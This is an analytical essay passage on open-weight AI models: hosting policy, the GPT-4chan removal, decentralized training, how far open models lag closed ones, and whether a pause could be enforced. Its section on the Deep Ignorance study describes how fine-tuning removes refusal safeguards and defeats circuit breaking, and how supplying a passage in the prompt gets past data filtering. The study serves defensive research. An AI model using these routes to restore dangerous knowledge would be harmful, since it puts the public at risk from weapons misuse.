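Hugging Face told NTIA that models designed for harassment or non-consensual imagery should be treated like malware, and that its own content policy covers them. It also supported keeping some data out of training to make general models harder to misuse. Delangue conceded to Congress that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", and he wanted detailed documentation for every AI system, however open. He has since accepted that governments may seek more transparency from the leading companies, provided they exempt small developers.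 He and Amodei largely agree on that exemption, but they differ over whether a powerful model should have to undergo tests before publication.

On the August podcast, Biderman also said that if the only goal were the safest possible world, nobody should be developing frontier models, "just full stop". She thought the way to a safer world was to make AI systems less able to act by themselves. This puts her closer to the supporters of a pause than to Delangue, who considers the risk of extinction close to zero. Her position shows that someone can defend open weights while believing that the most advanced models are dangerous.

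### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Most safeguards work by training a finished model to refuse harmful requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (small adjustments to the weights), or fewer, can make it accessible again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Ignorance* whether a model would be harder to make harmful through fine-tuning if dangerous material had been left out of its training data. The team, which included Biderman, came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

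The team started with a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program searched the training data for these terms and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total. A small language model could then review the rest and keep any documents about harmless biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped this review and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The full two-stage filter required less than 1% of the compute used for training.

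The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It then asked the models harmless questions whose answers indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the original four-option questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. It also created a harder test in which the model never saw the options together. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on this test, and their abilities in unrelated subjects did not decline.

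O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics.

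Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. An amateur could afford to rent these, so the results are better evidence about cheap attacks than about well-funded ones. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan and carry out an attack.

A more immediate weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in the prompt. When the team gave it a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a passage can also read it without the model. This is less reassuring if the model is part of an agent that can search for hundreds of passages and combine them.

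Filtering works only if the developer cooperates, and it doesn't affect weights that have already been released. It may also suit biology better than cybersecurity, where knowing how to attack a system overlaps heavily with knowing how to build and defend one. Still, it gives open developers a safeguard that lasts after release. If governments adopted the tests that Amodei wants, filtering could help an open model pass them. He also mentioned promising research on making open weights safer.

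### Official advice and the July 2026 letter

President Biden ordered a study of the question, and NTIA published its report in July 2024. It advised the government not to restrict the publication of weights for the time being. NTIA found that the evidence did not show a need for restrictions, but did not rule them out for later models. It recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Like Hugging Face, it judged open weights by the risks and benefits they add.

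The question returned two years later, after reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. According to PPC Land, the industry's open letter of 24 July followed within days. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) asked the government to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories also argued that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, should remain a legitimate technique, and that narrow legal and commercial measures should deal with unlawful copying.

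The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. They wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted tests before release. Waiting for harm is reasonable when a manufacturer can recall the product. With published weights, by the time harm is demonstrated it is too late to withhold the model that caused it, although the evidence can still inform decisions about the next one.

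Hugging Face was one of the letter's 25 original signatories, and EleutherAI signed later. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Google and OpenAI, although Axios had described OpenAI two days before the letter as united with Anthropic against open models. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature" restrictions, so a company could sign it and still support mandatory tests for the most capable models. Anthropic did not sign, which Willison called notable, and LAION was not on the August list either.

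## Can the open ecosystem be halted?

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that withholding weights was futile because others would soon build similar models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, turned this into a case against regulation. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, and possibly licences to train them. Howard called attempts to control AI "pointless and ineffective". He argued that people can obtain weights by bribery or blackmail and share them for free, and that governments can't enforce limits on compute because people all over the world can link their computers to train a model together. He wanted the law to regulate risky uses of AI rather than its development.

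Howard also warned that licensing would shut most people out of the most powerful technology in history, which it could do only if it worked on most people. So his argument is only that control would fail against thieves, governments and any company that could spend about $100 million, his estimate of what GPT-4 cost to train. That is a serious objection to licensing, but it doesn't show that control has no effect.

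Halting open AI could mean recalling published copies, stopping hosts from distributing models, or stopping developers from training new ones. Howard's argument is much stronger for some of these than others.

### Copies already in circulation

Howard is right that nobody can recall published weights, but a government could still make the largest models harder to use. Many people would have to rent a server to run one, and a law could ban cloud companies from running specific models. Such a law would do little about small models that run on a laptop.

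Copies of older open models normally matter less as better models appear, but a pause would slow that process. If no better models appeared, the open models already in circulation would stay close to the best available, and people could keep fine-tuning them and building agents with them.

### What Hugging Face can remove

Hugging Face's first well-known removal was of a model called GPT-4chan, in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, had made it by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. He let the model post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. On the model's discussion page, under the title *Decision to Post*, a user called KCramer asked why he had let it post unfiltered. Kilcher challenged another critic to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but freely available models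 such as GPT-J did not. This was a marginal-risk argument, made two years before Kapoor and colleagues set out their method.

Delangue replied that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate", but that after much internal debate the company had decided to keep the model, provided that Kilcher warned users about its problems and the tool for trying it in a browser was off. Delangue thought researchers could learn from the model. Users objected that anyone could still download it and automate harassment, so Hugging Face hurried out a gating feature, which puts conditions on access. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, according to Fortune (2022). Gorwa and Veale (2023) report in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that staff eventually blocked access completely. One user had meanwhile put a copy on the Internet Archive and posted the link in KCramer's thread.

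Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. In June 2023 it adopted a list of restricted content that applies to models as well as comments. The list includes malware, sexual content involving minors, hate speech, and content that promotes weapons development. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes possible steps when users flag a model as high-risk: making it less visible on the site, asking its owner to gate it or make it private, and disabling access. The policy in force in August 2026 also requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their models could produce child abuse or pro-terror material. It lets the company suspend accounts and extend moderation to new kinds of content as the technology advances, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms.

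The 2023 list restricts models for their purpose, their use or the harm they do, so a general-purpose model isn't restricted merely for being powerful. But the list also covers content that breaks "any applicable law or regulation". If a government banned the publication of certain weights, Hugging Face could therefore remove them under its existing rules.

Hugging Face has sometimes removed models on much weaker grounds. In 2023 it took down a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, because the underlying software's licence prohibited political activities. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such songs as legitimate satire, and that GitHub, a similar site for software, apparently refused to remove comparable tools worldwide. A legal duty to remove models could therefore lead a cautious host to remove too much.

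It could also leave many models online. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users organised an archive on Discord and reuploaded the models, and 404 Media found 5,000 of them on Hugging Face that July. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company had not banned the most prolific uploaders it had identified. Hugging Face said its team was always working to find content that broke its guidelines. A duty on all hosts would have made it harder to move the models from one large host to another, though users could still have turned to private file-sharing.

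### Training a model over the internet

Howard's most ambitious claim was that volunteers could train large models together. He noted that gaming computers had more computing capacity than the world was using for AI, and that projects like Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, had already coordinated computers on a large scale.

The main obstacle to training large models on home computers is communication. In a data centre, thousands of chips exchange updates after every training step. If home computers did the same over typical internet connections, training a model the size of China's DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Engineers work around this by letting each participant train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary of the changes.

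In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants took 30 training steps between exchanges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, because a program checked whether contributions improved the model and rejected those that scored poorly. The model roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in the same month as Howard's essay. It scored 67.1% to Llama's 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% to Llama's 84.3% on a test of common sense.

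That is impressive for a group of strangers, but each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so these were not gamers. *Agora* (2026) comes closer to what Howard described. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The project divided the model between participants, so nobody needed a machine that could hold all of it. It processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have with the same computing power.

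Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest joint runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in joint training was growing about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier training, so the gap would close in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thought volunteer networks were unlikely to gather enough chips to catch up this decade. It also calculated that Folding@home at its peak could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Howard's comparison was therefore reasonable for the models of 2023, but frontier models now use much more compute.

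Regulators can find the largest training runs fairly easily. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that big training sites are conspicuous and belong to a few companies, whereas a run shared over the internet has no central point of control. A pause limited to training near the frontier could therefore be enforced mainly by inspecting data centres. Howard's warning that enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers applies to a much broader ban that also covers models small enough for volunteers to train.

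### Who can train the leading open models

Biderman's 2023 statement to the AI Insight Forum also counts against the idea that compute is beyond control. She asked the US government to fund more computing power for open research, because no American academic institution had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more. EleutherAI itself was using a government supercomputer, under a grant it shared with LAION and the Canadian institute Mila. Open researchers would not have needed the state so badly if volunteers could easily have assembled the machines themselves, and a government that supplies compute can also withhold it.

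But Biderman added that five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had trained models of that size. Of the five largest public language models at the time, only the smallest came from the United States. Even then, an American halt would have stopped few of the leading open projects.

It would leave out even more of them now. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the preceding year, more than those of any other country. Delangue said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese developers led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Downloads measure popularity rather than ability, and small models are easy to download many times. Still, the share shows how much of the open ecosystem depends on developers whom the US government cannot order to stop. It could order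 Hugging Face to stop distributing their models, but the developers could publish the same files on a Chinese site.

These developers are mostly companies with offices, staff and data centres, so Beijing could stop them if it wanted to. The main obstacle to halting the most capable open models is reaching international agreement. Howard's networks of volunteers are a smaller obstacle.

### If closed laboratories stopped for six months

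A pause that bound only closed laboratories would give open developers time to catch up. How much time they need depends on how far behind they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first public closed model to match it. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

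Estimates of the lag depend on the date and the tests. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* estimated the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may also have stronger models they haven't released.

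Suppose closed laboratories stop improving their models for six months while open developers keep advancing as fast as before. If open developers start three months behind, they catch up halfway through the pause and finish three months ahead. The table changes one assumption at a time, with leads and lags measured in months of progress at the pre-pause pace.

| Illustrative assumption | Open developers after six months |
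|---|---|
| Three-month lag, same pace | Three months ahead |
| Six-month lag, same pace | Level |
| Nine-month lag, same pace | Three months behind |
| Three-month lag, half the pace because chips are scarce | Level |
| Three-month lag, same pace until level, then half because there is no better model to learn from | One and a half months ahead |
| Three-month lag, and the pause forbids anyone to exceed the closed frontier | Level |
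| Three-month lag, and the pause stops all progress | Three months behind |

The main uncertainty is whether open developers could keep their pace if closed developers paused. American laboratories and agencies accuse Chinese developers of relying on distillation from closed models. Distillation could help them catch up with the paused models, but after that they would have no better model to learn from. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese models after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, which many people took as confirmation of the charge. Kimi K3.1 Pro then appeared in October and narrowed the gap on one index from 12 points to 3. 佘 considers this the clearest counterexample to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. It is reasonable evidence against so strong a claim, but the developer might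 have collected useful answers before the defences improved, and one release can't show how much those answers contributed.

Chips may be a tighter limit. 佘 acknowledges that Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in computing power and money. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The shortage affected the service rather than the training of the next model, though the two can compete for the same chips. It also gave Moonshot a reason to publish the weights, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. A chip shortage can therefore slow open developers without making them less open. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) argues that the long-term prospects of open models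 depend more on economics than on ability.

A pause on closed laboratories might ease these limits for some of their rivals. If OpenAI and Anthropic needed fewer chips for training, Amazon could buy or keep more for Ergo's successors, while Moonshot's share would depend partly on American export rules. A pause meant to reduce danger could therefore put developers who publish their weights in the lead, unless it covered them too. Such a pause could make the most advanced models available for public download as easily as it could push advanced work into secrecy, which LAION had predicted a slowdown would do.

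### A ban after the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, predicts in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) that governments will ban open weights after the first serious harm. He thinks the public dislikes making sacrifices to prevent a future threat but tends to overreact once harm has occurred. If criminals used an open model to do billions of dollars of damage, or if such a model helped a terrorist kill two people with anthrax instead of one, he expects governments to panic and ban all open models. He therefore advises people who worry about AI not to use their political influence to seek a ban now. He calls himself neutral on open weights, and thinks they could help people avoid dependence on a few corporations.

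His plan relies on early harms being small. He expects AI to make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and most bioterrorist attacks so far have killed nobody. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempts between those two points, in which case the first warning would be a catastrophe. Investigators would also have to establish that an open model was responsible, which could be difficult if it ran on a private machine and its developer had no record of its use.

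The break-in at Hugging Face in July doesn't test his prediction, since the models responsible were closed. The companies that signed the July letter in defence of open weights would probably resist a ban after an incident that caused moderate harm, though perhaps not after one that killed people.

Astral Codex Ten also relies on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give society time to notice a danger before everyone could download a model that posed it. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model is already only about three months behind. A pause that bound only the closed laboratories would shorten the lead further and, under the assumptions in the first row of the table, eliminate it after three months.
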